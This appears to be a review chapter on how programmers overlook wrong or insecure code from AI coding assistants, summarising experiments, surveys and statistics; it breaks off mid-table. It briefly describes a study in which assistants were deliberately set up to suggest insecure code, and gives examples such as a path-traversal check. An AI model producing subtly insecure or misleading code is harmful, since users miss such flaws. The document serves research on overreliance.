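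In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned programmers to work with or without GPT-4o mini, a chat model. Ten people with the model and 15 without it had up to two hours to fix nine small faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers can state formally what each part of a program must do. A prover checks a fix against these statements for every possible input, so a fix can't pass just because the tests missed a case.

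The group without the model solved more tasks correctly. Participants with the model also tended to spend longer on bugs they failed to fix. The researchers observed "hallucination loops", in which a participant tried a plausible but wrong suggestion, saw the prover reject it, adjusted the code and tried again without getting any closer to a fix. In other cases, the model's answer contained the correct change among several irrelevant ones, and one participant gave up before reaching it.

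In the 2024 experiment, a deceptive suggestion took no extra time and usually left wrong code behind. In this study, the prover let participants see that a suggestion had failed, so they mainly lost time. Code pasted from the model became part of a final version only once. The groups were small and uneven, partly because all four no-shows were in the model group, and Huang and colleagues did not attempt detailed statistics. GPT-4o mini is also much weaker than the models of late 2026 and was probably poor at Eiffel, a rare language.

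Biolo and colleagues' planned experiment on security flaws is closer to the 2024 design. Participants see some of the tests while they work, and the researchers run hidden tests on the final version. A "fake fix" passes the visible functional tests but fails at least one security test. The researchers expect people who use a model to produce more fake fixes.

The only results so far come from a pilot in which eight doctoral students made 16 repair attempts with GPT-4o mini and 16 without it. They produced secure repairs in eight attempts with the model and seven without it. Attempts took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 without. Participants said they knew little about the flaws and trusted the model's output without checking it much. Even so, the two fake fixes both came from attempts without the model, though with so few attempts, a split this uneven would occur by chance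 about half the time.

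## Mistakes that programmers miss or find late

Programmers who are debugging already know that something is wrong, but those who ask a chat model a question or let an assistant write new code often have no failing test to warn them. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, programmers overlooked about two in five wrong chat answers, handed in code that worked but was insecure, and sometimes lost most of a session to one wrong completion. Many still liked the tools, partly because they gave their opinion before they knew about the mistakes.

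### Wrong answers to programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The sample balanced popular and obscure questions, old and new ones, and conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. The researchers compared ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

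A single wrong term was enough for an answer to count as incorrect. ChatGPT misunderstood the question in 54% of the wrong answers, made false statements in 36%, gave faulty code in 28% and used wrong terminology in 12%. Some answers had several of these problems. About seven in ten wrong answers contained no faulty code, so running the code might not have exposed the mistake. For example, when one person asked why a web page did not show its file upload area, ChatGPT suggested checking the file's path and other things unrelated to the missing upload area.

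Twelve people then judged answers to eight of the questions. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one, in random order and with the same formatting. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. Five of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong. Participants could run code and search the web, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant judged about five questions in 20 minutes, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

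The participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. If five eighths of the 56 pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer, this figure rests on about 35 judgements. Its 95% confidence interval would then run from 23% to 56%, even if all the judgements were independent. The participants were more alert than most people who use a chat model, because the researchers had asked them to rate correctness and encouraged them to check, but they had only about four minutes per question.

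The 12 participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Since 63% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, someone who ignored correctness would have chosen a similar share of wrong answers, assuming that participants rated the eight questions about equally often. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance. But there is no sign in these figures that they chose ChatGPT less often when it was wrong, although ten of them named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

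### Length and tone

Seven of the 12 participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but they could easily have missed one with so few participants.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers, and 77% of ChatGPT's answers contained repetition or other unnecessary material. Participants rated the human answers as more concise. Length may still have helped ChatGPT, because an answer that covers every part of a question seems to come from someone who understands it. A longer answer also gives the reader more to check in the same time.

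The researchers also compared the language of another 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher for confident language and used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often. They also contained fewer warnings about the risks of a solution. Of the six participants who said language influenced their preference, four favoured ChatGPT's polite, structured answers and two favoured the casual human ones. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

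The study can't show how much the tone mattered, because each wrong answer came in only one version. A direct test would present the same mistake in a polished explanation to one group and in a blunt sentence to another. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites related experiments outside programming, with AI decision aids, in which explanations could make people rely more on the AI whether or not it was right.

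### Code that works but is not secure

A program can do everything its author wants and still let an attacker in. Ordinary unit tests rarely reveal the vulnerability, because they check how the program behaves when used as intended.

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, had up to two hours for a set of short tasks with well-known security pitfalls. Random assignment gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could use the web. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. This is the share of participants whose solution to each of the others was secure:

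| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

These mistakes can be easy to miss, as the folder task shows. The program had to refuse any file outside `/safedir`, but the assistant often suggested checking only whether the path starts with that name. The path `/safedir/../private.txt` passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program opens a file outside `/safedir`. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then for one that stays inside the folder, and accepted this check.

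Testing didn't always catch mistakes. In the signing task, a participant received code that worked except for a missing import, used the error message to find which library to add, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests could not show that the signature was insecure.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Perry and colleagues adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming, and estimated a coefficient of −0.63 for the assistant across all the tasks (standard error 0.33). This means the odds of a secure solution were about 0.53 times as high with the assistant as without it (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.02). The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

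One of the results for single tasks is also doubtful. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote database code that an attacker could manipulate, compared with 7% of those without it, a significant difference (p = 0.041). But the paper's table lists the second figure as 21%, or three people instead of one. If the table is correct, the difference would not be significant (p of about 0.32).

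On every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did, even though they did worse on four of the five. Within the assistant group, those with insecure solutions trusted the assistant more on every task. On the folder task, their trust averaged 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions, but the size of this gap is uncertain because only four people with the assistant solved that task securely.

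Trust may have led people to check less. Or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant and written insecure code. In 87% of the secure solutions, participants had significantly changed the assistant's code, which takes some knowledge of what to change.

### What professional developers accepted

Most of those participants were students. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten had a tool that generates code from a description, ten had one that completes what they type, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers set up both tools to suggest insecure code and did not tell the participants.

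The table shows how many of the ten developers in each group wrote code with each weakness. The number in brackets is how many of them took it from the tool. For the encryption task, the group without a tool has only nine developers because one did not solve it.

| Weakness | Code generation | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 10 (9) | 8 (4) | 4 of 9 |
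| Weak encryption mode | 8 (8) | 3 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Attacker can change a database query | 9 (9) | 8 (3) | 9 |
| Attacker can run system commands | 7 (7) | 5 (3) | 2 |

Apart from the unsolved task, all the programs worked. Developers with the code generation tool usually started from its suggestion, so the insecure lines were there from the beginning. Most of those with the completion tool first looked for code on the web, and often already had the line they needed by the time the tool suggested something.

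The database row shows that accepting an insecure suggestion does not always make the code worse. Nine developers took the flawed query from the code generation tool, but nine of the ten without a tool also wrote an insecure query. For the encryption key and the system commands, developers without a tool did much better, so the suggestions probably did make the code worse in those tasks.

One developer using the completion tool, who worked in cybersecurity, had already chosen a safe encryption mode when the program stopped with an unrelated error. While trying to fix it, he accepted the tool's suggestion of the weak mode. Later he also accepted a key from the tool, explaining, "I wasn't up for figuring out the key length". Both times he was trying to get rid of an error message, and the suggestion seemed to offer a way to do that.

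In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, Oh and colleagues asked how often respondents trusted suggested code. While 51% trusted completions often or always, only 12% trusted generated code that often. Their reasons were mainly about whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. So even wary programmers may check whether the code works but overlook security flaws.

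### A study that found little harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) came to a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. C programmers manage memory themselves, and mistakes often create security holes. Half the participants received completions from a Codex model. Three of the researchers then read all the submitted code and recorded the weaknesses.

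Instead of asking whether the assistant made any difference, they asked whether its effect stayed within a tolerable limit:

rate with the assistant ≤ 1.1 × rate without it

The rate here is the number of severe weaknesses per line of code. The data supported the claim that the assistant does not raise this rate by more than 10% for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to support it for functions that passed their tests (p = 0.06). The 10% is the largest increase the researchers were willing to tolerate, not an increase they measured, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports it as a measured increase. In functions that passed their tests, the measured rate was 22% lower with the assistant. But the result depends on whether weaknesses are counted per line or per function. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe weaknesses with the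 assistant and 2.09 without it, an increase of 6%.

The researchers also traced the source of the weaknesses in the assisted programs. About 34% of the code came from suggestions, including those the students had modified, and this code contained 36% of the weaknesses. The model's code was therefore about as insecure as the students' own.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. Programmers already make so many memory errors in C that a model prone to the same errors changes little. In the encryption and signing tasks, security depends largely on choosing a safe library and using it properly. People who look this up may find a warning in the documentation that the assistant leaves out. So the harm depends on what programmers would have written without the suggestion, as it did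 in the database task.

### How a wrong completion becomes a long search

An insecure line can stay in a program for years without causing an error. Programmers find other mistakes within minutes, but fixing them still takes more work because later code already depends on them. Two early studies of GitHub Copilot recorded how this happens. In *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022), 20 people, 15 from universities and five from industry, talked through what they were doing as they programmed with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes. In *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), 24 people, 23 of them students, had 20 minutes for each of two Python tasks, one with Copilot and one with ordinary autocompletion.

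Programmers often accept a suggestion after only a glance. Participants who already knew what they wanted to write looked for familiar function names and structures, such as a loop in the expected place, instead of reading every line. Barke and colleagues call this "pattern matching". It lets programmers quickly reject a suggestion like fix D for the free-delivery bug, which multiplies the total by 0.9. But fix C, `return total > 49`, is harder to catch because it has exactly the expected shape. One participant, who had learned to double-check function names, said of a similar-looking one, "I could have been fooled".

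Other participants accepted suggestions they knew they didn't understand. Vaithilingam and colleagues observed eight cases of overreliance. One participant said, "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later". A participant in the security experiment also planned to trust the AI for now and test some code later. Putting off the check saves time if the code is right, but if it's wrong, the programmer has to find the mistake in a larger program.

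By then, the symptom may appear far from the cause. One of the participants in *Grounded Copilot*, an undergraduate who used the language Rust only occasionally, accepted a suggestion that opened a file for reading only. The program then failed when it tried to write to the file. In Rust, a mistake of this kind might look like this:

```
let mut file = File::open("numbers.txt")?;
// ... more code ...
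file.write_all(text.as_bytes())?;
```

`File::open` opens the file for reading but not writing. If the file exists, the first line runs without an error, and the failure appears only at the last line, even though that line is correct. Using `File::create` in the first line would fix the problem. Because the error message is about writing, it draws attention to the last line instead of the first, especially if the programmer never had to think about how to open the file.

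The participant spent a long time adding code to flush the file, which forces any waiting data onto the disk. Flushing is sensible to try when data fails to arrive, but it had nothing to do with the cause. The participant never found the error and could not complete the task.

Programmers usually remember why they wrote a line, which helps them guess which of their assumptions was wrong, but they have no such memory of generated code. Half of the 24 participants in Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment said they found Copilot's code hard to understand and change. A participant in the other study who could not find the fault in some generated plotting code would "rather just get it wrong myself". Sometimes it isn't clear whose mistake a bug is. Barke and colleagues also watched recorded livestreams of programmers using Copilot, one of whom was baffled by a bug that came from a leftover piece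 of a suggestion.

A wrong suggestion can also commit people to a bad approach. One participant in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study had to collect all the links on a web page. Copilot suggested a regular expression (a pattern for finding text), which is very hard to get right for this job. A tool that parses the structure of web pages would have been easier to use. The participant kept trying to repair the pattern until the 20 minutes were up.

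Twelve participants tried to repair wrong code, while seven said they would throw it away and write their own. A programmer has a rough idea of how long starting again will take, even if it looks wasteful. A repair might take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon, and participants tended to underestimate the effort. Five people failed their task with Copilot, compared with two with autocompletion, but the difference is not statistically significant. Wrong suggestions led to three of the five Copilot failures, and the recordings show how those three people got stuck.

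Once a mistake is in a program, a completion model may repeat it, because the model continues the code already there. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error through the work of the 24 assisted participants whose final programs contained it. The error first appeared in a suggestion in 17 cases and in the participant's file in the other seven. In five of those seven, the model later suggested it too. One participant received 20 suggestions with the error, accepted ten, and handed in a program with five copies of it.

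### Why early ratings cannot measure harm

Because programmers can't report harm from a mistake they haven't noticed, a worse tool can even get better ratings. Suppose that programmers rate each suggestion as soon as they accept or reject it. They give 4.5 out of 5 to anything that looks right and 2 to anything obviously wrong. An obvious mistake costs them one minute, and a mistake they discover later costs an hour. An update leaves the number of wrong suggestions unchanged but makes them more convincing:

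| Per 100 suggestions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong and noticed at once | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong and noticed later | 8 | 16 |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Time lost to mistakes | 8.2 hours | 16.1 hours |

Because fewer people notice the mistakes, the average rating goes up and the time lost almost doubles. The numbers are invented, but the security experiment had a similar pattern, in which the group that wrote less secure code was more confident.

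Asking people later solves only part of the problem. In Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment, participants filled in the final survey after both tasks, so the five who had failed with Copilot knew they had not finished. Yet 23 of the 24 participants, including at least four of those five, called Copilot more helpful than autocompletion. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16, compared with 4.45 for autocompletion. Several liked having a starting point even when the code was wrong.

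These people may have been right that Copilot helped them with part of the task, but they could not know how the task would have gone without it. Programmers might also never notice some mistakes, such as the folder check. To detect such harm, researchers need an outcome measure and a comparison group that worked without the suggestion.

### Overreliance with newer models

The error rates in these studies are out of date because they come from GPT-3.5 and early Codex models, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The rates had already started to fall when those models were in use. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that one measurement found 37% of Copilot's suggestions to be insecure, and a 2023 replication found 27%.

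When a model makes fewer mistakes, people may still miss a larger share of them. If ChatGPT was wrong in 52% of its answers and readers missed 39% of the wrong ones, about 20% of all answers were wrong without the reader noticing. Suppose a newer model is wrong only 5% of the time, but people miss 80% of its mistakes because the mistakes are subtle or because people are used to correct answers. Only 4% of its answers would then mislead them, so they would be much better off overall, even though each mistake would be about twice as likely to go unnoticed.

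Newer assistants also make different mistakes. An agent that runs its own code would probably discover the read-only file within seconds, because the program stops with an error. It would be less likely to notice the faulty folder check, because the program appears to work. If agents remove most errors that cause obvious failures, programmers will mainly have to look for hidden ones, which the participants in these experiments were worst at finding.

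In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 90% of respondents said they always or often verify generated code. More of them relied on reading it (78%) than on automated tests (46%). Of the respondents, 45% mostly or completely trusted generated code they had not modified, while 74% named over-dependence on AI tools as a problem.

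The study did not measure how well the checks work, and no survey can count the mistakes that respondents missed. Some of the interviews suggest gaps in the checks. One developer had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check how it behaved but not the code itself. That method would have caught the read-only file but probably not the folder check. Another developer admitted to occasionally submitting generated code without adequate review.

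*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed participants at two points in time. Engineers described moving from writing code to supervising it, and one called the work "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". The study's figures show that the balance between creating and verifying code shifted, but not that reviewing increased. If assistants produce more code and people spend no more time on review, each line gets less attention.

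Some checks can also create false confidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that earlier studies disagree about whether people can reliably judge a result by looking at the data it produces. This check worked in one study but made people overconfident about incorrect results in another. The same paper cites research in which people relied less on a wrong AI when they had to engage with the task before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. A programmer could similarly decide what should happen to an order of 49.50 euros before looking at a suggested fix, a check that Fix C would fail.

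## How experience and working style change the judgement

Most of the people who missed mistakes in these experiments were students, and experienced programmers might have caught more. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure experience differently. How people like to work also affects how they check a suggestion.

### What counts as experience

*Measuring Programming Experience* (Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 161 papers on how people understand programs. Of these, 47 measured experience by years of programming, 19 by education, and 12 by participants' ratings of themselves. Only three tested participants beforehand, and two relied on a manager's judgement. 39 papers did not explain their measure, and 45 did not mention experience.

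Feigenspan and colleagues compared the measures with actual skill by giving 128 students at three German universities 40 minutes for ten tasks. In most tasks, the students had to work out what a short Java program would print.

| Measure of experience | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|
| Own rating from 1 to 10 | 0.54 |
| Own rating compared with classmates | 0.40 |
| Years of programming | 0.36 |
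| Own rating for Java | 0.28 |
| Years of work on larger projects, e.g. in a company | 0.00 |

Self-rating had the strongest correlation, but because of a technical error, only 70 students answered the question with the scale from 1 to 10. The 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.69, compared with 0.19 to 0.50 for years of programming, so the advantage may be small. The zero in the last row is unsurprising because few second-year students have worked on large projects. Feigenspan and colleagues warn that years of programming may be the better measure for professionals.

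Later studies also favour self-rating over years of experience. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), participants' performance correlated at 0.59 with how they rated themselves against their peers, but at only 0.15 with years of programming. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) found no significant relationship between years of Java and how accurately people understood Java code. Self-rating still can't replace a test. In a pilot for *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 60 people estimated how many of 16 Python questions they had answered correctly, and their estimates correlated at just 0.35 with their scores.

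People's descriptions of their own experience can change within weeks, even when the labels are broad. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed people who program mainly by prompting a model. They asked participants twice, about four weeks apart, whether they were non-developers, novices or professionals. Of the 96 people whose answers they could match, 25 chose a different label the second time.

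"Experience" can mean skill in programming, knowledge of a particular language, or practice with AI tools. Somebody who has written C for 20 years may spot a faulty condition at once but miss the read-only file in the Rust example. Somebody who has used Copilot for a year may have learned to distrust plausible function names without being a good programmer. In IBM's translation experiment, recent practice with Python predicted success.

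Few researchers separate these kinds of experience. A 2022 review of research on programmers' mental models included 63 studies that took experience into account, and ten of those looked at experience with the specific task. The kinds also tend to occur together. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, half of the professionals had been programming by prompt for more than a year, while most non-developers had started more recently. A difference between these groups could therefore come from practice with the tools.

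### Beginners who were helped and beginners who were misled

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed 21 students from an introductory C++ course at a small American university. Each student had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. The students could use Copilot and ChatGPT, and their professor had discussed the tools' mistakes in class. The students thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

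All but one student finished. The researchers reviewed their notes and the recordings and labelled difficulties, such as misunderstanding the problem or following a misleading suggestion. Eleven students had no such difficulties and took 12 minutes on average, while the other ten took 23.

Students without difficulties usually knew what they wanted to write before Copilot suggested it. One accepted two of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. Another glanced at a suggestion, said "No I don't want that" and carried on. Prather and colleagues call this "negative expertise", a term from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky for knowing what does not work.

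Two students went wrong because of a suggestion. One was writing a loop when Copilot proposed `total+=num;`, which adds up the numbers instead of counting them. The program had no variable called `total`, so the student created one and kept building on the wrong idea. After the student corrected this, ChatGPT also recommended adding up the numbers. The other student accepted a suggested line with several numbered variables and wrote a program that handled exactly four numbers and passed one of 25 tests.

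The remaining eight students struggled for other reasons. One misread the task as counting even and odd numbers, and Copilot completed that program. Several kept losing their train of thought because new suggestions interrupted them.

In the interviews, many of these students described the tools more favourably than one would expect from the recordings. The student who had planned for four numbers called Copilot helpful. So did the student who ran out of time, despite finding its wrong suggestions distracting. Another said that ChatGPT "acts like a teacher". But while trying to write the inside of a loop, this student had been looking at the part of ChatGPT's code that prints the result, and had ended up copying the whole program.

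Prather and colleagues report that struggling students accepted an average of 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for students without difficulties. These averages count a student who ran out of time as having no difficulties. Moving that student to the struggling group, where they belong, changes the rates to 32.5% and 25.1%, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.14. The sample was too small to show whether previous programming experience mattered, although students with lower grades had more of the difficulties linked to AI.

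The study also does not show that the tools caused the struggling. In an earlier study with the same task and no AI, 11 of 31 students failed to finish, compared with one of 21 here. Weaker students probably would have struggled anyway, and with AI most of them at least produced a working program. But the students who failed in the earlier study knew they had failed. Nine of the ten struggling students here finished with a correct program, and most of the ten seemed to think they understood more than they did.

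Other studies of beginners found similar problems. Students in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) struggled to tell whether a model's feedback was correct unless both the feedback and the code were simple. Many who succeeded had run the code. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used a task designed so that GPT-3.5 would tend to get it wrong. After several failed attempts, one student received a reply that the faulty code was already correct, and concluded that the exercise had no solution. Another student received a correct solution, miscopied it, and then dismissed the solution.

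### Correct explanations that students overrated

Students can misjudge correct help as well. Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, asked 106 first-year students to fix six C programs that did not compile. Each student received the compiler's error message for two programs, an expert's explanation for two, and GPT-4's explanation for two. GPT-4's explanations contained no major errors and always included the corrected code.

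The table shows how many seconds each kind of explanation saved compared with the compiler's message, based on the median time of students who fixed the program. For a sixth error, the kind of message made no significant difference.

| Error | GPT-4's explanation | Expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `#const` instead of `#define` | 5 (not significant) | 44 |
| Reserved word used as a name | 29 | 63 |
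| Missing parameter | −15 | 1 (not significant) |
| Missing curly brace | 51 (not significant) | 122 |
| New value for a constant | 6 (not significant) | 53 |

GPT-4's explanations made students significantly faster on one program and slower on another. The expert's explanations did better than GPT-4's on four programs (the paper's conclusion gives the number as five), although both recommended equivalent fixes. The expert's explanations were also shorter, and students rated their length just right in 88% of answers.

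On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated GPT-4's explanations 0.69 points higher than the compiler's messages, and the expert's 1.27 points higher. They were right to prefer the expert's version, but they gave GPT-4 credit for help that rarely made them faster.

The times leave out students who gave up, so they may miss one benefit. Students skipped a program ten times with the compiler's message, three times with GPT-4's explanation and never with the expert's. Santos and Becker report no significant difference, but with 212 attempts for each kind of message, a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.002. This result would be weaker if some students skipped more than once. Still, GPT-4's explanations may have kept some students from giving up without making the others faster.

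### Working styles

Two programmers with the same experience may check a suggestion differently. Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues studied this with 20 students at the University of Auckland (*Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). The students had 40 minutes to write, debug and restructure Java code with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud, then a 15-minute interview.

Before the sessions, the students filled in a questionnaire from GenderMag, a method for checking whether software suits people who think in different ways. The questionnaire covers five aspects of a person's style: motivation, confidence with technology, attitude to risk, way of processing information and way of learning. The researchers compared students above the group's median with those below it on each aspect separately, so a student could be above the median on one aspect and below it on another.

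The way students processed information affected what they accepted as proof that code was correct. Those who preferred to pick out a few details often trusted code once it passed the tests, while those who preferred to read everything first wanted to know why it worked. One student in the second group said, "it says it all passed, but I'm not sure if I trust it". Many in that group checked suggestions line by line, but they also had to read long explanations in a separate panel.

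Students' attitudes to risk affected how they responded to suggestions, because Copilot users often have to accept a change before they can test it. Students who were comfortable with risk accepted suggestions readily, knowing they could undo them. Cautious students worried about breaking working code and sometimes declined a suggestion or asked for another, though one kept a change without being sure whether it altered what the program did.

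Less confident students tended to follow Copilot's approach instead of their own, and several felt guilty about relying on it. More confident students stuck to their plans and were annoyed when Copilot kept suggesting a different solution. A less confident student might therefore be relieved to accept a suggestion that a more confident student would find irritating.

These styles could affect who catches a deceptive suggestion. Someone who trusts code once the tests pass would accept fix C for the free-delivery bug, `total > 49`, while someone who reads every line might notice the problem. But Kerr and colleagues did not measure who accepted wrong code. They looked for contrasts in 90 combinations of theme and style, found 15 that suggested a problem with Copilot's design, and did not test them statistically. They acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect programming experience.

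### Why experts might report more harm, or less

In the Ratchet survey, experienced participants called wrong fixes harmful or confusing in 40% of their answers, compared with 24% for the others. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, experienced programmers may report more harm because they notice more errors. But the opposite result would also be plausible, because they may discard bad suggestions too quickly to be much affected by them.

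| Measure | If experts notice more errors | If experts discard bad suggestions cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of wrong code | More often "harmful" | More often "ignorable" |
| Wrong code in the final program | Less | Less |
| Time spent on a wrong suggestion | The same or more, because of extra checking | Less |

Both explanations predict that experts leave less wrong code in their programs, so only ratings and time can tell them apart. They can also both be true. The average time a programmer loses to a wrong suggestion is

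t + (1 − d) · L

where t is the time needed to judge it, d is the chance of noticing the error, and L is the time lost if the error goes unnoticed. Suppose that L is 60 minutes. A novice who takes one minute and notices 60% of errors loses 25 minutes on average. An expert who takes half a minute and notices 90% loses 6.5 minutes. If both call a suggestion harmful whenever they notice an error, the expert reports harm more often but suffers less of it.

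In Xu, Liu and colleagues' (2025) study of bug explanations, five programmers with three years' experience gave lower ratings than five with one year, which fits the idea that experts are more critical. But the researchers had selected cases in which the models had located the bug correctly, so the more experienced group may simply have been harder to please.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compared how programmers rated working with and without AI. Those with at least five years' experience rated work with AI 0.64 points lower than work without it, while the difference for less experienced programmers was only 0.10. About half of the gap between the groups came from experienced programmers rating work without AI more highly. They rated work with AI 0.26 points lower than less experienced programmers did, but this difference was not statistically significant (p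 = 0.31). The survey covered programming in general rather than incorrect suggestions.

Fawzy and colleagues found no significant differences in how 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals perceived the quality of generated code. The groups differed more in how they said they handled it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only non-developers said they never do. Less experienced participants relied more on asking the model again and had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong. If these answers are accurate, professionals check more, which should help them notice errors but also takes time.

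There is little direct evidence on whether experts lose less time than novices to incorrect suggestions. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer with AI tools. This fits poorly with the idea that experts lose little time to bad suggestions, but the figure covers all their work with the tools and includes no comparison with novices. As its title states, the paper also found that novices create more review work for maintainers when vibe coding. Maintainers may therefore lose time to novices' mistakes, which a study measuring only the novices' time would miss.

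It is also uncertain whether experts are better at noticing deceptive errors. Eladawy and colleagues' debugging experiment found no significant effect of experience, though all its participants were students. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which comments in generated code affected how much of it people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments don't change what a program does, so experienced programmers, too, seem to respond to how code is presented.

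The best evidence that programmers can reject unhelpful suggestions with little effort comes from Prather and colleagues' study, where the more successful students dismissed them at a glance despite being beginners. These students had a plan to compare each suggestion with, and the task was small enough to keep in mind. A deceptive suggestion may match the programmer's plan, as the insecure code did for many of the professional developers in Oh and colleagues' study.

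## What working developers say about code that is almost right

Most of the experiments described so far had few participants, many of them students. Stack Overflow's annual survey reaches tens of thousands of people, mainly professional developers, but it asks about AI tools in general rather than particular pieces of code. In 2025, the most common complaint was that AI output was almost right. A year later, Stack Overflow reported a large rise in trust in AI tools, but most of it may come from a change in the answer options.

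### The most common frustration

Stack Overflow (2025) asked which problems people had encountered when using AI tools and let them tick several answers. There were 31,476 responses.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" | 66% |
| Debugging AI-generated code takes more time | 45% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 24% |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20% |
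| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4% |

Another 12% wrote in their own answer. The third row makes the first one harder to interpret, because nearly a quarter of the respondents hardly use the tools. The share of regular users who ticked "almost right" could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the people who hardly use the tools also ticked it.

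The question was whether people had ever encountered a problem, not how often. If each suggestion has a 2% chance of being a near miss, someone who receives 50 suggestions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The 66% is therefore consistent with a tool that is wrong every day or one that is rarely wrong. The 45% who said debugging takes longer may still save time overall if the tool writes the code quickly enough.

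Stack Overflow's blog post about the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), swaps the two largest figures. It gives 45% as the share frustrated by almost-right code and 66% as the share who spend more time fixing it, while the results page gives 66% for frustration and 45% for extra fixing time.

### Trust by experience

In the same survey, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. The table's figures for trust, distrust and favourable views of AI tools each combine two degrees of response.

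| Group | Answers on trust | Trust | Distrust | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 2,781 | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| 1–5 years of work | 6,254 | 34% | 43% | 63% |
| 5–10 years | 5,931 | 33% | 46% | 63% |
| More than 10 years | 12,908 | 31% | 47% | 60% |

Experienced developers are the most cautious, as Stack Overflow says, but they are only three percentage points less trusting than people in their first five years of work. With so many respondents, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to predict how any one developer will react to a suggestion.

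The learners trusted the tools' accuracy more than any other group did but had the least favourable view of using them. A learner might believe that the code is usually right and still dislike the tool, perhaps because it does the exercise for them. Trust in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how favourably people view the tools, and the reverse is also true.

The published results do not break down the frustrations by experience level, so they can't show whether experts run into more near misses than beginners or simply notice more of them.

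### Why trust did not rise from 31% to 87%

For the next survey, whose results appeared in October 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with descriptions of when people trust AI output. This is how 14,304 respondents answered:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
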